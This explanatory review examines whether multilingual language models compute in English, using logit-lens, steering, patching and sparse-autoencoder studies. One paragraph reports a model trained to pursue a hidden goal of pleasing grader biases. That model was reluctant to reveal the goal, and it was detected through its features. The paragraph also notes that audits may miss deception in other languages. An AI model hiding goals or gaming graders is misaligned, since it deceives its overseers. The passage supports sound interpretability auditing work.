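# Does a multilingual language model think in English, and can a feature dictionary trained on English cover concepts from other languages?

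## What does it mean for a model to "think in English", and what is a dictionary of features?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that continues a text, piece by piece, in any of several languages. Most such models learned mainly from English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training text of Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released openly, is 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. The full training text is two trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), so the Chinese share is still about 2.6 billion tokens. Llama-2 can translate into Chinese, but researchers disagree about how such models do it. A popular explanation is that the model works in English internally and translates at the end. The paper cites a 2023 news report according to which a chatbot thinks in English and "translates the conversation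 at the last moment into Estonian".

Whether this is right also affects the tools researchers use to look inside models, such as the sparse autoencoder, a "dictionary" that breaks a model's internal state into separate concepts. Some of these dictionaries were trained on mostly English text. If the model handles every language in an English-like form, such a dictionary may work for all of them. Otherwise, it may have no entry for a concept that the model learned from Chinese or Estonian text.

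"Thinking" here means a model's hidden computation, not the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. The language of the written reasoning is easy to see, and researchers can change it. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) did so by starting the reasoning with a translation of the words "Okay, the user is asking". The hidden computation is harder to observe, and it can differ from the written reasoning, since models often settle on the right answer before they finish writing the steps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) traces this early settling in 11 languages and finds that it broadly follows the English pattern, so whether reasoning models think in English is still an open question.

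### From words to vectors and back

The model first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Llama-2. English words are often single tokens, while words in other languages are more likely to be split into several. Only 13% of the Russian test words and 43% of the German test words that Wendler and colleagues used were single tokens.

Each token then gets a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update from the vectors of this token and all earlier ones, and adds the update to what is already there:

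h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + update_j( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

where h(i, j) is the vector of token i after layer j. This running vector, which each token keeps and every layer adds to, is the residual stream. Its value at a given layer is an activation. Nothing in an activation is marked as French or Chinese; it is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and any claim about its "language" is a claim about where that point lies.

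In the output step, which follows the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Two consequences of this design recur in the debate. First, researchers can apply the output step early and read a middle layer as words, because the vector has the same length at every layer. This method is known as the logit lens. Second, the scores depend only on the vector's components along the rows of the matrix, so any component at right angles to all the rows doesn't affect the scores, though later layers can still use it.

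### Four things the phrase can mean

One test prompt in Wendler and colleagues' study gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" (flower) with its translation left blank. Llama-2 correctly fills in "花". Everyone agrees on the input and output but not on what the vector holds in between, and "the model thinks in English" could mean at least two of the four proposed answers.

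Under the English pivot hypothesis, the model turns "fleur" into "flower", processes that as it would in an English text, and converts the result into "花" in the last layers. The idea is somewhat plausible, since translating a prompt into English before giving it to a model is a known way to get better answers. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, come closest to defending the hypothesis. They argue that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, regardless of the input and output languages, and that words carrying much of the meaning appear in near-English form before the model translates them. But they conclude only that the representation is "heavily shaped by English", which is also compatible with a weaker role for English than the hypothesis claims.

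Wendler and colleagues make the weaker claim, called here an English-biased concept space. On this account, the middle layers represent a concept, FLOWER, that is not a word in any language. Its vector lies nearer to "flower" than to "花" because the model saw much more English in training. "Flower" is therefore the closest label when someone decodes the vector into words, but the model does not translate into English. The vector also carries a lot of information unrelated to the next word, such as the context and the language the answer should be in.

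A language-neutral concept space drops the bias. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write down what full independence of concept and language might look like:

z = z_concept + z_language

with the two parts in subspaces at right angles to each other. Change the language part from Chinese to Italian, and "花" becomes "fiore". Change the concept part from FLOWER to LEMON, and "花" becomes "柠檬". English is one setting of the language part among many. It is worth noticing that the equation does not settle where the concept part lies. It could be fully separable from language and still sit closer to English words than to others, so the neutral and the biased hypotheses shade into each other.

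The last possibility is that the model processes each language separately. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running side by side inside the company's model. Dumas and colleagues give a more exact version for translation, in which the model forms a specifically French representation of "fleur" and then applies a mapping specific to the French–Chinese pair, with no FLOWER concept shared between the two languages.

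Writers on the subject often use fewer than four categories. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) sorts earlier work by whether it describes a space centred on the main training language or a language-agnostic one. It puts Wendler and colleagues in the second category, although the middle layers in their study yield English words. The hypotheses are easier to distinguish by their predictions.

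| Hypothesis | Words nearest to the middle-layer vector | Averaging the vectors for "fleur", "flower" and German "Blume" | A concept for which English has no word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pivot | "flower" | "花" still follows | An English approximation takes its place |
| English-biased concept space | "flower", with "花" further off | "花" still follows | It has its own direction, perhaps close to an English neighbour |
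| Language-neutral concept space | No language has a systematic lead | "花" still follows | It has its own direction |
| Separate processing | French or Chinese words | An unusable mixture | It has a direction within one language's machinery |

Reading out words from a model's internal states cannot show whether the model uses English as a pivot or is only biased toward English, because "flower" appears in both cases. Averaging, the test that Dumas and colleagues proposed, can rule out separate processing for each language but little else. The pivot hypothesis differs from all the others in what it predicts for concepts without an English word, but few experiments have used such concepts.

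Real models may not fit neatly into one row. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), the leading middle-layer words for English recordings were 52.6% English and 38.5% Chinese, which is neither an English pivot nor an even spread. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports sharing between languages in models that had no dominant training language, so such sharing does not seem to need English.

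### How a dictionary works

Looking at an activation's numbers one at a time is a poor way to find out which concepts it contains, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Each neuron therefore helps represent several concepts.

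A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small, separate network, and researchers train it on the activations of a model that has already finished its own training. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and produces a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero. The decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation as x̂:

f = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

W and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space, and the matching entry of f is the weight on that direction. A feature is a direction together with its activation value. The feature "fires" when that value is above zero. Some papers, such as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), use "dictionary" for the decoder alone, but the word can also mean the whole trained network.

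*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models that each contain between about 16,000 and a million features. They are built so that only about 10 to 150 features fire on a typical token. The features come without names, so researchers label them by looking at the text on which they fire. For example, researchers labeled one feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet "sycophantic praise" because it fired on phrases like "a generous and gracious man".

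Training adjusts the two halves to make a loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of all the entries in f, so every active feature increases the loss, and λ sets how much. Without this penalty, the network could copy its input without separating anything. If λ is too large, too few features are active and the reconstruction gets worse. Shu and colleagues treat the choice of λ as a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and features that a person can interpret.

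The main variants differ in how they set feature values to zero. The original ReLU version sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty for the rest. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each feature a learned threshold and sets any value below it to zero. Its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their sizes.

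No dictionary rebuilds an activation perfectly. The difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, and no feature describes it. How serious the error is depends on how it is measured. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, then ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones. The dictionary reached 98.2% on a common score, where 0% is as bad as setting the activations to zero and 100% means no damage. Yet GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

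### The model's text and the dictionary's text

A dictionary learns only from the activations in its training sample. The loss is an average over that sample, so a direction that never occurs in it adds nothing to the loss, and training doesn't push the dictionary to represent it. How often a concept must occur before the dictionary learns a feature for it is a separate question.

A dictionary trained on English can still be applied to French, because the encoder accepts any vector of the right length. If the activation for "fleur" contains the direction that the dictionary learned from "flower", the same feature will fire. How much of French the dictionary covers therefore depends on how the model arranges its languages, on which the four hypotheses differ. If the model uses English as a pivot, French text produces middle-layer activations much like English ones, and the dictionary needs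 few additional features. If the model processes languages separately, hardly any features carry over. If the languages share a concept space, biased or neutral, one would expect the dictionary to cover common concepts, with gaps mainly in whatever is specific to one language.

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found features tied to particular languages. Removing the features for one language damaged the model's ability in that language and left the others almost unaffected. This is weaker evidence for separate processing than it may seem, because even a model that shares every concept across languages needs something specific to Chinese to pick "花" over "flower" at the end.

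Two language mixes therefore matter. The mix in the model's training text determines what concepts the model has and how it arranges them, while the mix in the dictionary's training text determines which concepts the dictionary had a chance to learn. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) varied only the model's mix. They trained one dictionary for Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and another for Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. Each dictionary was trained on 250 million tokens from the Pile, a mostly English collection, so the Aya-23 dictionary was trained mostly on English although the model is multilingual. McDougall and colleagues instead trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data.

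A dictionary can miss concepts from other languages even when its training text has the same mix of languages as the model's, because it is trained on much less text. If a dictionary for Llama-2 were trained on 250 million tokens in the same proportions as the model's training text, about 325,000 of those tokens would be Chinese, while the model learned from 2.6 billion Chinese tokens. The model could therefore have learned a concept that is rare in Chinese and absent from English, even though that concept barely appears in the dictionary's training text.

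Coverage is the extent to which a dictionary has features that fire on, and single out, the concepts that the model represents. Suppose the text used to train the dictionary never mentions hanami, the Japanese custom of gathering to look at cherry blossom. The concept may end up in the reconstruction error, with no feature firing on it. Alternatively, features for flowers and picnics may fire without any feature singling out hanami, so the dictionary would seem to cover the concept when it doesn't.

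For someone who uses features to audit a model, the second kind of miss is probably worse, because nothing looks wrong. Researchers already do such audits. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to play to the biases of the automatic graders in its training. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but researchers could detect it from the model's features. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 partly to help study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and gaps between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. Finding a feature is informative in any language if its label is right, but not finding one is informative only to the extent that the dictionary's coverage is good. Gao and colleagues caution that a dictionary with any reconstruction error may miss the features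 that matter most for behaviour. An auditor who sees no sign of deception in the features for a Thai conversation therefore needs to know whether the dictionary has a feature that would fire on deception in Thai.

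## Do a model's middle layers spell out English words?

Much of the evidence that language models work in English comes from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. When a model translates from French into Chinese, the lens often decodes the model's middle layers into English words. Translating through English and a bias toward English would both produce this result, so researchers have also used other measurements and interventions.

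### How the logit lens works

To predict the next token, a model uses the vector of the last token in the prompt. The logit lens takes that vector after any layer j and applies the output step to it:

P_j(t) = exp(u_t · h_j) / Σ_s exp(u_s · h_j)

Here h_j is the vector after layer j, rescaled as the model would rescale it before the output step, and u_t is the row of the output matrix for token t. The sum runs over all tokens s in the vocabulary. P_j is the model's real prediction at the last layer, and at an earlier layer it is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers left the vector unchanged.

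The lens gives probabilities for tokens, and many tokens belong to more than one language. "An", for instance, occurs in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts for Llama-2 that have only one correct next word, which clearly belongs to one language. They searched the vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translations are also single tokens, then translated the list into German, French and Russian. They dropped any word that begins with the same token as its English counterpart, such as "photographier", which begins with "photo". This left 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. If a word could begin with several tokens, they added their probabilities, so "fl" and "flow" both count towards "flower".

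The words appeared in three tasks. The translation task is the "fleur" prompt described earlier. In the repetition task, the model only has to copy a word. In the cloze task, the model has to fill a gap in a sentence. For example, the sentence might describe an object used to play soccer and basketball, and the model has to supply "ball" in the language of the prompt.

### English first, the target language last

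In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent has any noticeable probability during the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rises steeply and falls again, while that of the Chinese word grows slowly, overtakes it and jumps in the last five layers. Wendler and colleagues found this at all three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and found the same order in Mistral-7B, which is not a Llama model. The source languages in the translation task were German, French and Russian, so the model was not simply repeating English words from the prompt.

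One objection is that English has more single-token words. The lens decodes one token at a time, and the first fragment of a longer word may mean little by itself, so the lens could favor English even if the underlying concept were no closer to English. The repetition task gives this objection some support. Every Chinese test word is a single token, and its probability rises alongside that of the English word. In French, German and Russian, where many test words take several tokens, the English word's probability still rises first.

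But tokenization can't fully explain the English lead. In the translation and cloze tasks, English leads in the middle layers even though all the Chinese words are single tokens. The Estonian results don't fit either. Only one of the 99 Estonian words that Wendler and colleagues tried is a single token, yet Estonian overtook English in the middle layers when the 7-billion-parameter model copied Estonian words. The larger number of single-token English words probably inflates the English lead but doesn't cause it.

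### Why low "token energy" suggests concepts and not English words

An English word with a high probability at layer 50 looks like an English pivot. Wendler and colleagues argued against that reading by measuring how much of the activation has anything to do with output words. Their measure, token energy, compares the activation h with the rows of the output matrix:

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t / average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens

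The numerator measures how closely the activation aligns with the token directions, and the denominator measures the same thing for the tokens themselves. E is 1 when the activation aligns with the token directions as well as a typical token does, and 0 when it is at right angles to all of them, in which case the lens cannot detect anything in it.

When the largest model translates into Chinese, the measurements fall into three phases. Entropy here measures the uncertainty of the lens's prediction, and would be about 15 bits for a uniform guess over Llama-2's vocabulary.

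| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Token energy stays flat between layers 41 and 70, where English leads, and rises only when Chinese takes over. If the model first produced the word "flower" and then worked onward from it, one might expect high token energy in those layers, because the activation would resemble an output word. Wendler and colleagues take this pattern as evidence for an English-biased concept space. On their account, the last layers raise the token energy by discarding context and other information that isn't needed to predict the next word.

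English can have an overwhelming lead in the lens even when the activation points only slightly more toward the English token's vector than toward another language's. In the largest model, the rescaled activations have a length of about 90 and the token vectors an average length of about 1.5. A token's score is the product of these two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the activation and the token's vector. If the cosine for "flower" is 0.05 higher than for "花", its score is about 7 points higher, and the softmax makes its probability roughly 900 times as large.

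The argument makes an English pivot less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. Token energy reaches only about 30% even at the end, when the activation must encode a Chinese word, so 20% is not obviously too low for encoding an English one. Token energy would also be low if the model held the word "flower" along with plenty of context. The measure is also an average over the whole vocabulary and doesn't separate English tokens from the rest. Moving activations between prompts, as Dumas and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

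### Other lenses find other languages

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer already uses the format of the last one. The tuned lens relaxes this assumption by applying a trained correction at each layer, A_j h_j + b_j, that estimates the activation's final form before the output step. This often gives more sensible readings, but Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it because the correction is trained to match the model's final prediction. If a middle layer holds "flower" and the model goes on to write "花", the correction learns to turn one into the other, and the reading no longer shows any English stage.

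Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared both lenses with a method that doesn't decode words. They collected activations from text in each candidate language and, at every layer, fitted one Gaussian distribution (a bell-shaped cloud of points) per language, so they could calculate which language's cloud a new activation most probably belonged to. Across up to 12 models, the plain logit lens assigned the most probability to English, while the tuned lens and the clouds favoured the language of the task. The gap between the plain lens and the clouds was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers.

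Wendler and colleagues predicted the tuned lens result, so it does little to settle the question. The clouds are more informative because they show that an activation from French text still resembles other activations from French text at layers where the plain lens returns English words. This is hard to reconcile with a strict English pivot, unless the model stores the language of the answer separately. An English-biased concept space is more consistent with the result, since an activation there can carry a clear mark of French and still have "flower" as its nearest word. Bayazit and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the methods pick up different aspects of the activation and that none of them reveals a single internal language.

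A lens's top token also depends on the text used to fit the lens. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied lenses fitted on sample text to map a middle-layer activation to the last layer. They fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations of Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, whereas two lenses fitted separately on the same language differed for at most 10% of prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, lenses fitted on different languages gave different top tokens for up to 94% of prompts. The top tokens could even be in different languages.

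He and colleagues compared the content underlying the lenses' readings using a dictionary trained on the rows of the output matrix instead of on activations. With one lens fitted to English text and the other to German, the same feature contributed most to both top tokens for 81% of prompts at one layer of Qwen3.5-9B. The lenses often produced different words for the same content. The plain logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so this problem doesn't affect it directly. Still, the language of a decoded word can evidently come from the decoder, so it is not by itself evidence about the language of the computation.

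### Content words in whole sentences

Single words after a rigid template are unusual text. Schut and colleagues let models write freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. While Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil". The lens showed no English word before "du" or "le".

To see whether this was typical, they had each of four models generate 720 sentences. GPT-4o compared every generated word with the English words that the lens had decoded from the layers, and rated the best match from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation) counted as passing through English. By this standard, 69% of Mixtral-8x22B's Dutch words passed through English, along with 63% of its French, 71% of its German and 69% of its Mandarin words. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B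 were 51%, 57%, 58% and 55%. For Mandarin, Gemma-2-27B had the highest share, at 71%, and Aya-23-35B, which was built for 23 languages, had the lowest, at 41%. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did.

The criterion is generous. A single match at any layer is enough, and GPT-4o was told to accept "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop", which means "on which". Some words, such as Dutch "water", are spelled the same in English, so a match doesn't show which language the model is using. Schut and colleagues also looked only for English equivalents, so we don't know how often a German equivalent would turn up while a model writes Dutch. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much passes through English. The contrast between content words and grammatical words is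 less certain than it looks, because a word like "du" has no neat one-word English translation.

Comparing the models helps answer the tokenization objection. Gemma and Aya split the study's Mandarin test words into nearly the same number of tokens, 1.41 and 1.47 on average, yet the shares of Mandarin words they pass through English differ by 30 percentage points. Mixtral splits the Mandarin words into 3.52 tokens on average and the French words into 2.11, but passes only slightly more of the Mandarin words than the French ones through English. Something other than the number of tokens must account for most of these differences. The most likely candidate is the mix of languages in the training text.

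The middle layers sometimes predict English function words (words like "the" and "of") even when the model is writing in another language. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), the model translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. The total probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. For translation into Russian, Cyrillic characters stayed at 5–10% until layer 23 and reached 97% at layer 33. The paper interprets these results as the middle layers defaulting to English and other well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet, and later layers overriding that default. But the source language was English, so some of the English in the middle layers may be left over from the prompt.

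### The same effect in arithmetic, code and pictures

If English words in the middle layers are labels for concepts, they should also appear when the input is not in any human language. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, looked for them in several kinds of input. They began with ordinary text, taking 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. Between about layer 17 and layer 31 of Llama-3, the English translation of the next Chinese token was more probable than the token itself. (In a model trained mainly on Chinese, Chinese led in the middle layers instead.)

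They then gave Llama models sums and code. When Llama-3 had to complete an equation, the numeral and the English number word had similar probabilities until around layer 25, after which the numeral was more probable. At 6,923 commas inside lists in Python programs, the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured "and", and only the last layers favoured the token that came next. Before a value in a function call, the middle layers were closer to the English name of the argument, such as "end", than to the value the programmer had written.

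To test pictures, Wu and colleagues showed plain red, green, blue and black squares to LLaVA, a model that takes in both images and text. At some middle layers, the nearest token in the whole vocabulary was the right colour word more than 20% of the time, which is far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

These cases fit an English-biased concept space better than a pivot. A comma in a Python list is not a foreign word that needs translating, and "and" is a reasonable label for the idea that another item follows. But "and" also often follows a comma in English prose, so the lens may be picking up a competing next-token prediction that the model drops once it has processed the Python context. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with the lens, because it reads every activation as a prediction of the next token.

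### Steering with English directions

A lens reading could be a side effect that plays no part in producing the answer. Steering tests for this. Researchers add a direction v to the activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes:

h_j ← h_j + γv

The number γ sets the strength. A direction for love, for instance, can be the average activation for sentences about love minus the average for sentences about hate.

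Schut and colleagues built such directions for 72 words, from "animal" to "thermodynamics", using ten sentences and ten prompts per word in each of five languages. They added a second direction that pushed the model towards the desired output language. An attempt succeeded if the new sentence contained the target word and did not get stuck repeating itself. Directions computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and output were in another language and the alternative was a direction computed from that language. English directions also depended least on the choice of layer. On average, steering succeeded at 20–40% of the layers.

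Schut and colleagues argue that the space must be centred on English, because directions from every language would work equally well in a universal space, and English directions worked better. But the directions for one topic were very similar across languages, with a cosine of about 0.8, and adding a language direction made them more similar still. That looks like a shared concept plus a language component, much as in the equation that Dumas and colleagues proposed. English directions may also work better because they contain less noise, since the models saw far more English in training and split English words into fewer tokens.

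English also does not always have an advantage. Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative sentiment in 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts, using the difference between "Good" and "Bad" or between the equivalent words in the language of the text. English worked about as well as the text's own language, without making the output much less fluent. Their task had two sentiments instead of 72 topics, so the studies do not strictly contradict each other. But a language-neutral concept space predicts equal performance, so the case for an English centre rests mainly on one experiment.

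Wu and colleagues had more striking success with inputs other than text. They gave Llama an equation such as "4=1+3" and, at the plus sign, added the difference between two English number words to make the next number smaller by one. When the added difference was scaled up enough, the model wrote "2" and then "+1" to keep the sum correct in more than 90% of cases. English directions for "start" and "end" changed up to 67% of 159 Python function calls from one argument to two. In images with two coloured areas, they replaced the activations for one colour with the English word for another. At the best layers, a model named the new colour and still named the unchanged one correctly more than 80% of the time.

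The later layers can evidently use directions for English words, so the lens readings are not just a by-product. But this does not show that the model normally computes by way of English words. A direction for "red" could work because it lies near the model's concept of red, as we would expect if its concept space were biased toward English.

Schut and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile their conclusion with that of Wendler and colleagues. A model may encode a concept in several forms and use only some of them when it generates text. The two studies also used different tasks, and completing a template with one correct answer is less demanding than open-ended writing. Schut and colleagues also blended the activations for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch. Accuracy stayed roughly between the accuracies for the two languages, which suggests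 a shared representation of the fact, but the models answered in English most often.

### Does a steady internal language improve performance?

If models rely on an internal language, disturbing it should make them worse at their tasks. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tests this on the Japanese-trained LLM-jp-3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. The models had to translate words or answer questions about particular countries, with 2,000 questions per setting. To disturb the internal language, the researchers put text about Japanese, Chinese or English-speaking culture before each question, filling 20% to 100% of the maximum input length. They then used the logit lens to identify the leading language at each layer in the second half of the model. Their consistency score is low when one language leads steadily and higher when the leading language changes between layers and the predictions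 also change sharply.

If a consistent internal language helps, low scores should go with high accuracy, giving a correlation close to −1. For LLM-jp-3, the correlation was −0.97 on English questions preceded by English text. For Gemma 3, the correlations on English questions were positive, from 0.85 to 0.98. The paper concludes that good performance does not always require a consistent internal language, because models adapt to the target language near the last layers.

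This reading is reasonable, but the test behind it is weak. Each correlation on the country questions rests on only five points, one for each amount of added text. On the English questions, Gemma's consistency score stayed between 0.02 and 0.03, so it barely varied enough to correlate with anything. The score also depends entirely on the logit lens, and a change in the leading language may mean only that two words were almost equally close to the activation.

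Reasoning models allow a cleaner comparison. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, which appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, uses 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning at various points and asked for the answer at once. They summed up the results in a latent reasoning score:

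LRS = ∫ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr

Here r is the share of the reasoning shown to the model, a(r) is the model's accuracy, and g(r) is the share of correct answers that the visible text already stated. A high score means that the model could often give the correct answer before the reasoning stated it. The largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in French, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On much harder competition problems, it scored only 0.06 even in English.

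The researchers then used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer from layer to layer. The answers are numbers, written in the same digits in all 11 languages, so a larger English vocabulary gives English no advantage. The curves had much the same shape in every language, which suggests that the model goes through similar steps in each. But the curves cannot show whether those steps take place in English, because digits like "18" do not belong to any one language.

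To look for an English slant, the researchers compared the model's activations on the same problem in English and other languages. Activations for widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, were more similar to the English ones than activations for Japanese or Telugu were. German activations stayed close to English even when the model got the answer wrong, while Thai activations were closer when it got the answer right. Swahili activations were less similar to English whether the answer was right or wrong, and relatively closer to other languages. The paper calls this an English-centred pathway. A language-neutral space that the model had learned well for some languages and poorly for others could produce a similar pattern, and some of the similarity may exist because the languages are related.

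The language in which a model writes its reasoning may depend on only the last few layers. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to the first token of the written reasoning in Japanese-capable models. Two of them, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, gave similar readings through most of their layers. Near the end, Swallow's readings shifted toward English tokens and CAT-Thinking's toward non-English ones. The paper treats these readings as suggestive, not causal, evidence. It compares only English with non-English tokens because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so a single token often can't be assigned to one or the other.

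## What happens when activations are moved between prompts in different languages?

Steering adds a direction to an activation. Activation patching replaces the activation altogether, using one that the model produced while reading a different prompt. Researchers first run the model on a source prompt and save the vector of one token after layer j. They then run the model on a target prompt, overwrite the vector of a chosen token at the same layer, and let the remaining layers continue:

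h_target(i, j) ← h_source(i′, j)

If the patch makes the output match the source prompt in some respect, the copied vector contained the relevant information and later layers used it. A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the vector may not have contained the information yet, or later layers may have recovered the target prompt's original information from its other tokens, which the patch doesn't change.

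### A book, a lemon and four possible answers

Dumas and colleagues moved activations between pairs of translation prompts in Llama-2-7B. In their main example, the source prompt lists five German words with their Italian translations, and the correct completion is the Italian word for "book". The target prompt has the same format but translates from French to Chinese, and the correct completion is the Chinese word for "lemon". Both prompts end with an opening quotation mark, just before the answer. They copied the activation vector at that quotation mark from the source prompt to the target prompt, one layer at a time, and repeated the experiment with 200 pairs of prompts.

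| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | Target prompt | Target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | Target prompt | Source prompt |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | Source prompt | Source prompt |

Patching between layers 12 and 16 changes the output language but not the concept. At these layers, the copied vector encodes that the answer should be in Italian but does not yet encode the concept, so later layers still get "lemon" from the French word in the target prompt. From about layer 17, the vector also encodes the concept "book".

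Before layer 12, the vector seems to contain nothing about the translation. Dumas and colleagues patched in vectors from source prompts that paired random words in random languages, so the model could not work out any task from them. These patches did no harm up to layer 11. At that depth, the vector probably just marks the place where an answer should go.

Three other models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, produced "limone" less often, which suggests that they determine the language and the concept at overlapping layers.

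The results in the table are consistent with a concept shared between languages, but also with separate processing, in which the model would settle on Italian and then use a mapping that works only from German to Italian. With ten languages, a model with shared concepts needs ten ways of turning a concept into a word, while a model with a separate mapping for each pair of languages, in each direction, needs ninety mappings.

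### Averaging a concept over five languages

To separate the two accounts, Dumas and colleagues patched the word being translated instead of the quotation mark. They overwrote the vector of the French word for "lemon" at layer j and every later layer, so that the new concept would reach the end of the prompt. When the replacement vectors came from a single German-to-Italian prompt for "book", the model produced the Chinese word for "book" if the patch began at any layer up to 15. Patches that began later had little effect, because information about "lemon" had already reached the end of the prompt.

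Next, they replaced the single source vector with the mean of five. The five prompts translated "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If each vector is a shared concept plus a language component, the mean is

(1/5) Σ (z_concept + z_language,k) = z_concept + (1/5) Σ z_language,k

where k runs over the five source languages. The concept is the same in every term, so it survives intact. The language components blend into something that belongs to no language. That should do little damage, because the model takes the output language from the examples in the target prompt. With separate processing there is no common term, and the mean is a mixture of five different representations that a French-to-Chinese mapping has no way to use.

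Averaging the activations over source prompts in several languages raised the probability of the correct Chinese word compared with using a single source prompt. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The model may represent a word slightly wrongly in any one language, and averaging cancels some of these errors. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts that differed only in their example words gave no such gain, so the benefit comes from using several languages. They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

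The averaged vectors also work for longer outputs. When the researchers patched them into a prompt for a definition, the models wrote definitions about as close to the reference ones as when the prompt contained the word itself.

The main experiment leaves room for a shortcut because Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so one of the averaged vectors came from the Chinese word for "book". *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) removed this possibility by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the averages. It tested EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages, on 398 nouns and checked the whole output word instead of its first token. For most language pairs, the patched model was at least as accurate as in ordinary translation.

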